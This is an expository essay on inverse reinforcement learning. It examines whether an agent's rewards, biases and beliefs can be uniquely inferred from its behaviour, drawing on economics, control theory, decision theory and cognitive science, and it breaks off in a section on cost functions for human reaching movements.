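The first agent computes values as if all its later choices will be optimal, while the second accounts for the randomness in its later choices. This difference affects which reward an observer infers, but not how ambiguous the reward is.

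A perfect agent reveals less about its preferences than an imperfect one. If a perfect agent always takes the motorway, an observer knows that it likes the motorway best, but can't tell whether the coast road is a close second or the worst road. An agent that sometimes takes other roads reveals how it ranks them all.

These ambiguities are harmless as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Any reward that fits the noisy agent's policy ranks all policies in that environment correctly, and even a perfect agent's policy is enough to find the best behaviour there. But Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models guarantees anything if either changes even slightly. By their measure of distance between rewards, two rewards that fit the same policy can be as far apart as possible in the new environment.

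The example shows how a slight difference can matter so much. Suppose the keen agent receives a reward of 2,000 per step in B and a penalty of about 2,001 for going there. It still goes half the time. If the dynamics change so that staying leads to B once in a thousand times, the agent will stay about 97% of the time, because even a tiny chance of reaching B without the penalty makes staying much more valuable. An observer with good reason to think that no reward exceeds about 10 could rule out this worst case, but the policy alone doesn't provide such a reason.

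### The same result in economics

Econometricians reached this result before machine learning researchers did. Kang attributes it to Magnac and Thesmar, who showed in 2002 that two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by a potential. Rawat and Rust also cite earlier work by Hotz and Miller (1993) and Rust (1994). They describe the first step of the inference as recovering differences in value between actions from the odds of choosing them. The problem arises in the next step, which divides each value into what the agent receives now and what it expects later.

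An agent's patience is just as hard to recover. Cao and colleagues' formula works for every discount factor γ, so the policy of a noisily rational agent fits γ = 0 as well as γ = 0.9999. Rust could test how far ahead Harold Zurcher looked only because he had assumed that running costs rise with mileage by a simple formula. Without that assumption, he could not have distinguished a Zurcher who plans years ahead from one who thinks only of the current month but dislikes engines more as their mileage rises.

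Yet the choice matters for prediction. If the keen agent's discount factor rose from 0.5 to 0.9, it would go to B 89% of the time, but the indifferent agent would still go half the time. Economists often assume a discount factor in advance. Rawat and Rust report that they could instead restrict the rewards in certain ways, as Abbring and Daljord did, or observe people with different planning horizons.

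The usual way to make the reward unique is to choose one action in each state, called the *anchor*, and treat its reward as known. For Zurcher's buses, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a price. Kang proves that the policy then determines every other reward, and calls the anchor a normalisation, meaning that it doesn't restrict the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a model that assumes the wrong reward for the anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions.

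In the example with A and B, setting the rewards for staying and for being in B to zero gives a unique reward for going, 0.69. The model with these rewards reproduces the original policy exactly. When staying also leads to B, the model predicts that the agent will stay 33% of the time, which is wrong for both the keen agent and the indifferent one. Kang is right that an anchor never prevents a model from fitting the policy, but for the same reason, a good fit is no evidence that the anchor is correct.

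An anchor can still be reasonable if something outside the model supports it. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction and pay by the episode. Readers can always stop, and Lee and colleagues assume that those who do get nothing further from the story. This assumption is more plausible than most anchors, and it allows the researchers to separate the enjoyment of one episode from the wish to find out what happens next.

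A unique answer is also possible without anchoring. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares criterion to pick one compatible reward, and prove how accurately it can be estimated from limited data. They acknowledge that this selects a representative of the set of compatible rewards without removing the ambiguity.

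Some predictions don't depend on which compatible reward the observer chooses. If somebody pays the agent one extra unit for going, and the dynamics stay the same, both the keen and the indifferent agent will go 65% of the time. The payment adds the same amount to every compatible reward, so the rewards still differ only by a potential, which doesn't affect behaviour. Similarly, if the price of an engine had risen by a known amount, every reward compatible with Zurcher's policy would have led to the same prediction of what he would do, provided that the observer knew how much a dollar mattered to him compared with the noise. The predictions could differ if the buses were sent on longer routes. Rawat and Rust cite research by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues on which predictions are the same for all compatible rewards.

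This helps those who think that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour. They can attribute the whole set of compatible rewards and make only the predictions that all of those rewards support. A realist will reply that the keen agent likes B and the indifferent agent doesn't, and that this was already true before anybody changed the dynamics.

### Disturbing what the agent does

The simplest test for an observer who can interfere as well as watch is to disturb something and see whether the system opposes the change. William Powers, who described organisms as control systems, formalised this test in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). The experimenter guesses which variable the system is controlling, then applies a disturbance that would change this variable if nothing opposed it. If the variable changes much less than expected, the experimenter keeps the guess. A marble in a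 bowl also returns to the bottom when pushed, without controlling anything. The experimenter must therefore also check that the system's own actions oppose the disturbance, and that they stop doing so when the system can no longer sense the variable.

Powers illustrated the test with a game. One person lays out four coins according to a secret rule, and another tries to discover the rule by moving them. Whenever a move breaks the rule, the first person rearranges the coins to satisfy it again. The second person can also learn a lot from the moves that get no reaction. For example, if turning a coin over never provokes a correction, the rule isn't about heads and tails.

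A system can pass this test without being optimal. The controller with a gain of 1.5 would pass because it holds its target against disturbances, even though no standard cost function fits its behaviour. The test therefore suits people who want to attribute goals from behaviour without assuming much about rationality. However, it only identifies what the system keeps steady, not why.

The cart passes the test too. If somebody shoves it away from the target, it comes back, and under a steady push of size 1 it settles one unit away instead of speeding off. But it does so for every value of c. A shove only puts the cart in a different state, and the policy already specifies what the cart does there. Disturbances are a good way to learn parts of a policy that the system rarely displays, but they can't distinguish rewards that produce the same policy in every state. To distinguish those, the observer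 has to change the effects of the agent's actions.

### Changing what actions lead to

Observing a perfectly optimal agent in a new environment shows only which actions are best there, so the experimenter may need many environments. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that suitably chosen environments are enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and a constant.

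Gambles illustrate how this can work. Suppose an agent prefers pears to apples and apples to nothing. The experimenter offers a choice between an apple for certain and a pear with probability p, and adjusts p until the agent's choice flips. If this happens at p = 0.3, the apple is worth 30% as much as the pear. Each choice can halve the remaining range, so ten choices determine the number to within about a thousandth. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later result by Amin and others, which limits how many mistakes the learner can make even if an adversary picks the tasks.

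A noisily rational agent reveals more about its reward in each environment than a perfectly rational one does. Cao and colleagues proved that if such an agent has the same reward in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, its two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

In the example's second environment, both actions lead to B, so the future is the same whatever the agent does and its choice depends only on the immediate rewards. If it stays 88% of the time, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the logarithm of 7.4 is 2, so the immediate reward for going must be 2 lower than for staying. In the original environment the agent was equally likely to stay and to go, so the prospect of B must make up for this difference exactly. This determines all three rewards up to a constant and shows that the agent is the keen one.

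Observing the agent under different dynamics doesn't always help to identify its cost. If the cart gets a motor that is twice as strong, its speed is still the rate of change of its distance from the target, so costs with different values of c still lead to the same behaviour. Changing the discount rate does distinguish these costs, and Cao and colleagues prove that this always works for linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

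Environments that differ only slightly are of little use in practice. Suppose that B is better than A by 4, and that the observer knows the original policy exactly and sees 100 choices in the second environment. If staying always leads to B there, the observer's estimate of this difference has a standard error of about 0.6. If staying leads to B only 1% of the time, the standard error is about 30.

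A deadline can replace the second environment. At the last move, neither agent has later moves to consider, so the keen agent stays 88% of the time and the indifferent agent 50%. The move before that shows how much the agent expects to gain from one step in B. Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows what the agent receives at the end, and the agent can reach every state by sufficiently varied routes. Zhang and Ringh note that a task with a fixed end doesn't have the ambiguity they found in tasks without one.

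Assuming that the reward depends only on the state, not the action, also removes the need for a second environment. In the example, this assumption leaves only the indifferent agent, which is wrong if going takes effort. But the assumption can be very useful when it holds. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A method that imitates an expert without separating reward from potential failed completely, but the robot developed a new way to crawl when given a reward learned by a method that does separate them. Kang stresses that the proof behind the second method also requires deterministic dynamics, sufficiently connected states and perfect training, and that the ambiguity returns if any of these is missing.

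The theorem about two environments assumes that one reward explains the behaviour in both, which is partly testable. In the example, any pair of policies fits some reward, but behaviour in a third environment may not fit it. If staying leads to B and going leads back to A, the keen agent should stay 97% of the time. If the real agent stayed half the time, no single reward would fit all three environments. A reward that passes such tests is more than a restatement of a policy, as is a cost that correctly predicts a controller's new gain. This is the best answer to the sceptic so far, and the realist can welcome it too, since the prediction succeeds only if something about the agent stays the same.

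The agent also has to know about each change, as in Kenton and colleagues' test. Otherwise the observer could mistake an agent that cares about the outcome for an indifferent one.

### Choosing the most informative environment

Villin and colleagues ask which environments an experimenter should choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. In a robotics laboratory, it may be easy to change the friction or the weight of objects, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

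Their method starts by using each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the agent's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the prediction error shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and that after the initial phase it doesn't depend on the number of available environments. For an environment outside the set, some error may remain however much data the observer collects, because predictions there may depend on aspects of the reward that no available environment reveals.

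Tests of the method used sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares, three of which had a reward. A version that skipped the initial phase was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as using the mazes in turn was after 100. The mathematical guarantees don't cover that version, and the full method took about 60 demonstrations to match its accuracy.

The method often chose mazes that were impossible to solve. With the rewards walled off, the agent wandered at random, which showed that it didn't prefer any of the squares it could reach. A conventional test of skill would have left these mazes out.

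In another experiment, Villin and colleagues used random environments with 20 states and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations and measured how badly its predictions could fail across 1,000 environments it hadn't seen. When the available environments differed from one another to varying degrees, the worst loss was 0.24 for a reward learned in a single environment and 0.20 for copying the agent's policy. Using the environments in turn also gave a worst loss of 0.20, while choosing them for how informative they were gave 0.13.

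The reward learned in a single environment therefore did worse than no reward at all. Ng and Russell had favoured learning rewards because they expected rewards to transfer better than policies. Here rewards transferred better only when the demonstrations came from several environments. When all the available environments provided the same information, the choice of environment made no difference, and copying the policy did about as well as learning a reward.

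Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how noisy the agent is. They show that if the second assumption is somewhat wrong, the extra error is proportional to how far the agent falls short of the assumed optimum. The second assumption was exactly right in their experiments, because the demonstrations came from simulated agents they had programmed to be as noisy as the observer assumed.

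## Whether goals can be separated from mistakes and false beliefs

People make systematic mistakes. They underestimate how long work takes, give in to temptation, and walk to shops that have closed. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. An observer who knows either that the student wanted to finish on time or that the student tends to underestimate work can infer the other. An observer who knows neither might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

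### Any goal fits with the right mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could infer both a person's reward and their behavioural model. The behavioural model is the rule that turns the reward into a policy, including all the person's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the complete policy, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. A reward and a behavioural model explain the policy if applying the model to the reward produces that policy.

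Their first theorem is that any reward can explain any policy. The one-line proof pairs the reward with a behavioural model under which the person would act exactly as observed, whatever the reward. Under such a model, Harold Zurcher could have wanted the buses of Madison to break down and still replaced their engines, because his wants had no influence on what he did.

A second environment was enough to distinguish the keen agent from the indifferent one only because the observer knew how both agents chose. Here the observer doesn't know how the person chooses, and can always suppose that the person's wants have no influence on their behaviour in the new environment either.

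This matters to anyone who wants to act on the person's behalf. *Regret* is how far the result falls short of the best possible one, as measured by the person's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever strategy a helper with no information about the reward uses, there is some reward under which the helper's regret is at least half the maximum possible. This is because every reward has an opposite. If the best and worst possible results differ by M under one reward, they swap places under the opposite reward, so the helper's regrets under the two rewards add up to M and one of them must be at least M/2. For example, if a mouse gets +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, or the reverse, a helper who tosses a coin to decide whether to provide cheese has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, out of a maximum of 2. Any other strategy has a higher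 expected regret in one of the two cases.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually deal with this much freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They then describe three odd explanations that fit every deterministic policy:

| Explanation | Reward | Behavioural model |
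|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent | 1 for doing exactly what the policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Its double negative | −1 for doing exactly what the policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent agent | 0 for everything | Follow the policy, whatever the reward |

All three are almost as simple as any explanation can be. Anyone who has a program for some other explanation can get the policy from it with a few extra lines, by applying the behavioural model to the reward. Anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into one of the three odd explanations with a few more. If K is the length of the shortest program and the two additions take c₁ and c₂ bits, then

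K(odd explanation) ≤ K(policy) + c₂ ≤ K(any explanation) + c₁ + c₂

Another rival explanation, which is harder to dismiss, reverses the sign of the reward in the correct explanation and supposes that the person always does what the correct model would predict for the opposite of this reversed reward. Under this explanation, a mouse that skilfully pursues cheese hates cheese and is skilled at getting what it hates. The mouse that turned towards the cheese 80% of the time fits a reward of +1 for cheese with β = 0.69, and it also fits a reward of −1 with β = −0.69. The two explanations are about equally long and predict the same behaviour in every possible environment.

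Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any explanation people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the odd ones. A reasonable explanation would have to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the explanation would have to cover why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to take sides where people disagree about what is rational. Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. None of these judgements follows from the policy, so including them makes the explanation longer.

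The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the correct explanation might be the single symbol 0 and every other explanation millions of symbols long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can perform operations such as applying a model to a reward or reversing a sign. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, so the restriction isn't a serious weakness.

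A better objection is that the greedy explanation may be only almost as simple as the correct one. For the robot with a planner, described earlier, the shortest program for the policy is probably the planner together with the goal of reaching the cheese. The greedy explanation would need that whole program inside its reward function, plus a few extra lines. A strict preference for the shortest explanation would then favour the correct one, if only by a few bits. Even someone who preferred the greedy explanation would have a copy of the planner and the goal, mislabelled as a reward function. So the argument is strongest for creatures whose policy has no such short program, and Armstrong and Mindermann think that humans are among them.

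Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider penalising explanations that take long to compute, but the indifferent agent only has to run the policy, so it takes about as long to compute as the policy itself. Requiring the reward and the behavioural model to be about equally complex excludes all three odd explanations, but not a mixture that treats the person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

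Dennett's standard excludes the three explanations because, like the story about the lectern, they add nothing to what an observer could already predict from knowing the policy. But it doesn't exclude the explanation that the mouse is skilled and hates cheese, which is as short and as useful as the correct one.

### Speech, brains and evolutionary history

Asking people what they want does not by itself separate their goals from their mistakes, because speaking is also behaviour, and a complete policy already includes the answers a person would give to every question. The answers are evidence of a goal only if people tend to know what they want and say so, which is an assumption about the behavioural model. This assumption is often a good one, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their values can depend on the order of the questions.

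Data about the brain are more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is very unlikely, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice bets that her hand is better. She may want to win the money and trust the odds, or she may have the opposite goal in this hand, to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

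Alice's bet fits both goals, but the process that led to it may not. She is after the money if she estimates her chances from the cards and bets when she expects to win, and after Bob if she estimates them from his manner and bets when she expects to lose. The theorem doesn't cover this evidence, because it concerns only explanations of the policy. To use the evidence, a researcher must know which activity in Alice's brain represents the cards and which represents winning. That requires a theory of what internal states represent, such as those Chalmers describes, and enough knowledge of the brain to apply it.

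Evolutionary history might supply a behavioural model. Some researchers treat biases as shortcuts that were efficient for brains with limited computing power in our ancestors' environments. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that deriving a model this way would be extremely difficult. They also object that it assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which is false, as the use of contraception clearly shows.

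### Large fears and likely fears

An observer who doesn't know what an agent believes faces a similar ambiguity, even if the agent is perfectly rational. Suppose one homeowner thinks a flood has a probability of 0.2 and would cost 10. Another thinks a flood has a probability of 0.4 and would cost 5. Both expect to lose 2 on average, so both will pay up to 2 for full protection. The observer can infer the product of the probability and the loss from what they will pay, but not either number separately.

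Bets can separate goals from beliefs. The first homeowner should pay up to 0.2 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is a flood, and the second should pay up to 0.4. The philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out a general method of this kind in the 1920s. The flood bet works only if a payment is worth the same with or without a flood, and a homeowner whose house has flooded may value money differently.

Without that assumption, the ambiguity returns in full. For the first homeowner, the expected value of any option is 0.2 times its value in a flood plus 0.8 times its value otherwise. Somebody else might think a flood is twice as likely, but value everything half as much in a flood and a third more otherwise. Because 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 and 0.6 × 4/3 = 0.8, this person would rank every option the same way, so no bet or insurance policy would distinguish the two.

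In *What Is Optimal About Motor Control?* (2011), the neuroscientist Karl Friston argued that prior beliefs can replace cost functions entirely. On this account, the brain predicts that the hand will reach the cup, and the muscles make the prediction come true. One can translate any cost into such a belief by making the probability of an outcome proportional to exp(−cost), so that an outcome whose cost is lower by 2 is about 7.4 times as probable.

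Such a translation is to be expected, since beliefs and costs trade off, and it predicts the same movement. But the translated beliefs don't behave like ordinary ones. Someone who finds a shop closed stops believing that it is open, while a thirsty person who finds the cup out of reach keeps "predicting" that they will drink and moves closer. Friston's account therefore still needs to distinguish beliefs that change to fit the evidence from beliefs that the agent acts to fulfil, which function as goals.

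The philosopher Donald Davidson studied a closely related problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). Suppose an interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language and can tell which sentences the speaker accepts as true. Which sentences the speaker accepts depends on both what they mean and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, which is to interpret speakers so that most of their beliefs are true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He thought this was necessary rather than generous, because without a background of agreement the interpreter would have no reason to attribute any beliefs to the speaker.

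Applied to goals, charity means assuming that people's beliefs are mostly true and their actions mostly sensible. This rules out the interpretation that the mouse hates cheese but always ends up seeking it. If floods happen one year in five, charity also favours the interpretation that the homeowner believes the probability of a flood is 0.2. But some people have exaggerated fears, and the charitable interpretation is wrong about them.

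### What a slightly wrong model can do

An observer who relies on charity has an approximate model of behaviour, and better psychology would improve the model without making it exact. Skalse and Abate remark in their longer study of these problems that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model produces only a small error in the inferred reward.

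*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and around 0.5 if they are more or less unrelated. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true one in almost any environment.

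Suppose a commuter can go straight home or pass through a park, and always goes straight home. The commuter's discount factor is 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer might infer a reward that includes a bonus of 910 for entering the park and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.91, the penalty is worth 910 at entry, so it cancels the bonus and the reward fits the observed behaviour. With the commuter's real discount factor, the penalty is worth only 900, so the park appears to be worth 10 extra. The best route under the inferred reward may then be through the park, although the commuter never goes that way. Published estimates of how much people discount the future differ by far more than 0.01.

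Errors about the dynamics are just as serious. Suppose that a person on slippery ground tries to step right, and is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally ahead on the right or diagonally behind on the right. One reward gives 1 for each of these landings. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both rewards average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour on slippery ground. An observer who thinks that nobody ever slips would expect the person to step right under the first reward and to avoid doing so under the second.

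Small errors in the record of behaviour can also change the inferred goal. A noisily rational mouse that turns towards the cheese 50.1% of the time likes cheese a little, but at 49.9% it dislikes cheese a little. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model is sensitive to small errors in this way, even if the observer rules out rewards as close to zero as this mouse's.

Being wrong about the amount of noise, by contrast, is harmless, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards.

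These are worst cases. An observer with good reason to exclude such extreme rewards would be much safer from large errors, as with the keen agent's reward of 2,000. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that nobody can guarantee an accurate inference without such restrictions, but not how large the error usually is.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) offer some evidence on this question from simulated people, because no experimenter can look up a real person's reward to check the answer. They changed one part of Bellman's equation at a time. Lowering the discount factor produced short-sighted people, distorting the probabilities produced optimists and pessimists, and changing how rewards count produced people who hate losses. An observer then used Bayes' rule to choose among 64 possible rewards in 20 small random environments.

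An observer who wrongly assumed that a biased person was merely noisy could do worse than one who made no inference and kept the initial probabilities. In many cases, though, knowing the type of bias was enough, even without knowing its strength. Even an observer who assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better than one who assumed noise. This is encouraging because psychologists know much more about which biases people have than about how strong each one is in a particular person.

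### When mistakes are informative

A bias can also make a goal easier to infer if the observer knows the exact bias. For every type of bias except the one based on losses, Chan and colleagues found a strength at which a biased person revealed more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. This extends Skalse and Abate's finding that noisy agents reveal more than perfect ones.

In a driving simulation, worse planning made a driver's goals easier to infer. The driver had to merge into another lane, and the observer had to work out which of four rewards the driver had, which takes 2 bits of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four rewards, so their behaviour revealed less than 0.01 bits. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, because those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in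 front, while the others merged. However, the observer knew exactly how many steps ahead the drivers planned, which nobody knows about a real driver.

### Inferring the biases too

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, treat a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise as unknown, assign a prior probability to each possibility, and infer all four at once. They model temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days ahead counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. By this rule, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But the person would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, and will want to reverse that choice when the thirtieth day arrives, which never happens with ordinary discounting.

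In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Either she is very erratic, or she is naive about her own impatience and didn't foresee the temptation. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She may know her own weakness. Or, if there is a closed noodle shop on that route, she may have wanted noodles and believed the shop was open. The calculation keeps both explanations and links the belief to the preference, so that the surer Beth was that the shop was open, the more she must have liked noodles.

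In another example, a person eats doughnuts on two trips out of three. A model that allows only for noise infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, and the figure rises if the observer initially considers erratic behaviour less likely. The conclusion depends heavily on which biases the observer thought possible before seeing any trips.

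Even knowing a person's bias exactly may not be enough to infer their goals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes a person deciding whether to join a gym. Membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit, which comes one step after the exercise, is 30. With hyperbolic discounting, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 beforehand, so it beats staying at home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it is better to leave. A naive person joins but never exercises, a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join, and a resolute person joins and exercises as planned.

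Skalse and Abate prove that watching such people generally doesn't reveal what they would do if they discounted in the ordinary way, even when the observer knows their exact discounting rule. Suppose a second person enjoys joining (+1), slightly dislikes exercising (−1) and gets no benefit from it. Like the naive person, this person values joining at 1 and, once there, exercising at −1. If both are naive and equally noisy (β = 1), both join 73% of the time and exercise on 27% of their visits. Without their impatience, the first would exercise, for a gain of 14, while the second would still go home. Their rewards differ by a version of potential shaping adapted to naive agents.

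Shah and colleagues tried to avoid guessing which biases people have by training a neural network to learn the behavioural model from examples. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this requires assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments and that simple models are more likely. These assumptions don't rule out the explanation with the reversed reward, so they added another. In one version, they assumed that the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks, and can learn the behavioural model from those and apply it to the others. In the other, they assumed that the person is close to optimal, and started the network as a model of an optimal planner.

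Learning the behavioural model could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting errors were much larger than the benefit. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better, even when the network had access to some of the true rewards.

### Teachers who are each partly competent

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) limits the effect of people's mistakes without modelling the mistakes themselves. For each demonstrator, the observer sets how far that person's results may fall short of the best possible, and rejects every reward under which they fall short by more than that. The remaining rewards must be compatible with all the demonstrators, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set.

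None of the demonstrators has to be nearly optimal if they are competent at different things. Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid of 20 × 20 squares with 20 portals that move the agent to another square. Each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best result under the inferred reward. With their method, this error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method based on noisy rationality, it barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550. The standard method tends to treat common behaviour as desirable, and nearly all of these demonstrators ignored nearly all of the portals.

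The same difference appeared in a small language model trained to score responses to arithmetic problems that required five tools, using examples from demonstrators who could each use only one. The model scored the correct response above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the standard method. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time.

The declared limits take the place of a behavioural model. They rule out the reversed reward because it would make competent demonstrators look much worse than the limits allow. If the limits are too strict, the observer rejects the true reward, and if they are as loose as possible, the observer cannot reject any reward. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance, but judging performance presumably requires some independent idea of the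 goal. No limit can rule out a reward that is the same for every action, because it makes all behaviour optimal. To avoid selecting such a reward, Kim and colleagues choose the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy they assume to be much worse.

### How people manage

People routinely attribute goals to one another, usually from a few seconds of behaviour, and they often agree. They appear to start in infancy. In 1995 György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed twelve-month-old infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large one. When the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the barrier. The infants then looked longer when the small circle repeated the jump than when it went straight to the large circle, even though they hadn't seen the straight path before. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect.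 Other infants, who had first seen the same jump when the barrier wasn't in the way and the jump was unnecessary, showed no such difference.

Gergely and Csibra concluded that infants expect agents to reach their goals efficiently, given the obstacles in their way. In a later experiment, an agent jumped while a screen hid the space beneath it, and one-year-olds seemed to infer from the jump that there was an obstacle behind the screen.

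In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed adults a dot moving around a simple map with walls and three marked places, and asked them at various points to rate how likely each place was to be the dot's goal. The researchers calculated the same probabilities by assuming that the dot was noisily rational and applying Bayes' rule. When the calculation allowed for the dot changing its goal on the way, it matched people's average ratings closely, with a correlation above 0.9. It did better than a version with a single fixed goal and better than a rule of thumb based on the dot's latest movement.

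People also allow for weaknesses more specific than noise. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to rate explanations of Alice's and Beth's walks. Participants gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

None of these experiments tests whether the attributions were correct. The researchers drew the paths themselves, so there was no real goal to identify. The close fit in Baker and colleagues' experiment is evidence that people assume something like noisy rationality when they interpret others, but it is not evidence that people actually behave that way.

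### Knowledge or convention

People agree about one another's goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what counts as approximately rational. Their conclusion must be right for the reversed reward. A mouse that loves cheese and a mouse that hates cheese but always seeks it would behave identically everywhere, so no experience could have taught anybody to prefer one description.

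There may be no fact about whether a mouse that heads for cheese loves cheese and plans well, or hates cheese and plans in reverse. If an engineer rewrites a robot's planner to minimise its distance from the cheese instead of maximising its closeness, the robot's goal hasn't changed. Wanting something roughly means tending to bring it about, and people who say the mouse loves cheese are following that convention. The second description is harmless as long as the reward and the planner stay together, but it becomes dangerous if somebody gives the reward alone to a machine that pursues it competently.

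Other shared assumptions are about facts, so people can test them. An observer can tell Beth that the noodle shop has closed and see which way she walks next time, or ask the student for a written estimate before the next paper and compare it with the time the paper takes. These tests also rely on assumptions, for example that Beth understood and that her tastes haven't changed, but further tests can check those one at a time. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who doubts every assumption at once, which no scientist does.

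Alice's doughnuts are an intermediate case. Her desire for them at the shop door could be a bias that hid her real preference for the café, or it could be as real as the preference she left home with. Evans and colleagues take her preferences to be the values she would assign without any discounting, which favours the one she had when she set out. Even an observer who knew everything Alice would ever do, and every step in her brain that led to it, would have to judge how she should live in order to choose between the two.

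## Whether cost functions fitted to human movement predict new movements

If costs inferred from behaviour predict new behaviour anywhere, they should do so when people reach for a target. The experimenter sets the task, which raises no questions about how a person should live. Participants can repeat it hundreds of times, and mechanics supplies most of the dynamics. Researchers have been proposing and testing such costs since the 1980s.

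### What different costs predict

People who move a hand between two points on a table follow a nearly straight path, and the hand's speed rises and falls in a smooth bell shape. In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan explained this with *minimum jerk*. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and their model picks the movement with the smallest total squared jerk. If the hand covers a distance D in time T, starting and ending at rest, its position at time t is

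x(t) = D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), where s = t/T

Under minimum jerk, the speed peaks exactly halfway through the movement, at 1.875 times its average. In the reaching experiment by Berret and colleagues, the peak was between 1.8 and 2.1 times the average, but it came early, after about 42% of the movement. According to *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement as an optimal control theory* (2026), minimum jerk gives more realistic movements than the same kind of cost on velocity or acceleration, but it doesn't reproduce every regular feature of fast movements.

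Minimum jerk concerns only the path of the hand, so it predicts the same path whether the hand is empty or holding a brick. Yoji Uno, Mitsuo Kawato and Ryoji Suzuki proposed in 1989 that people instead minimise changes in torque, the turning force at each joint. A loaded arm needs different torques, so the path that minimises torque change depends on the load.

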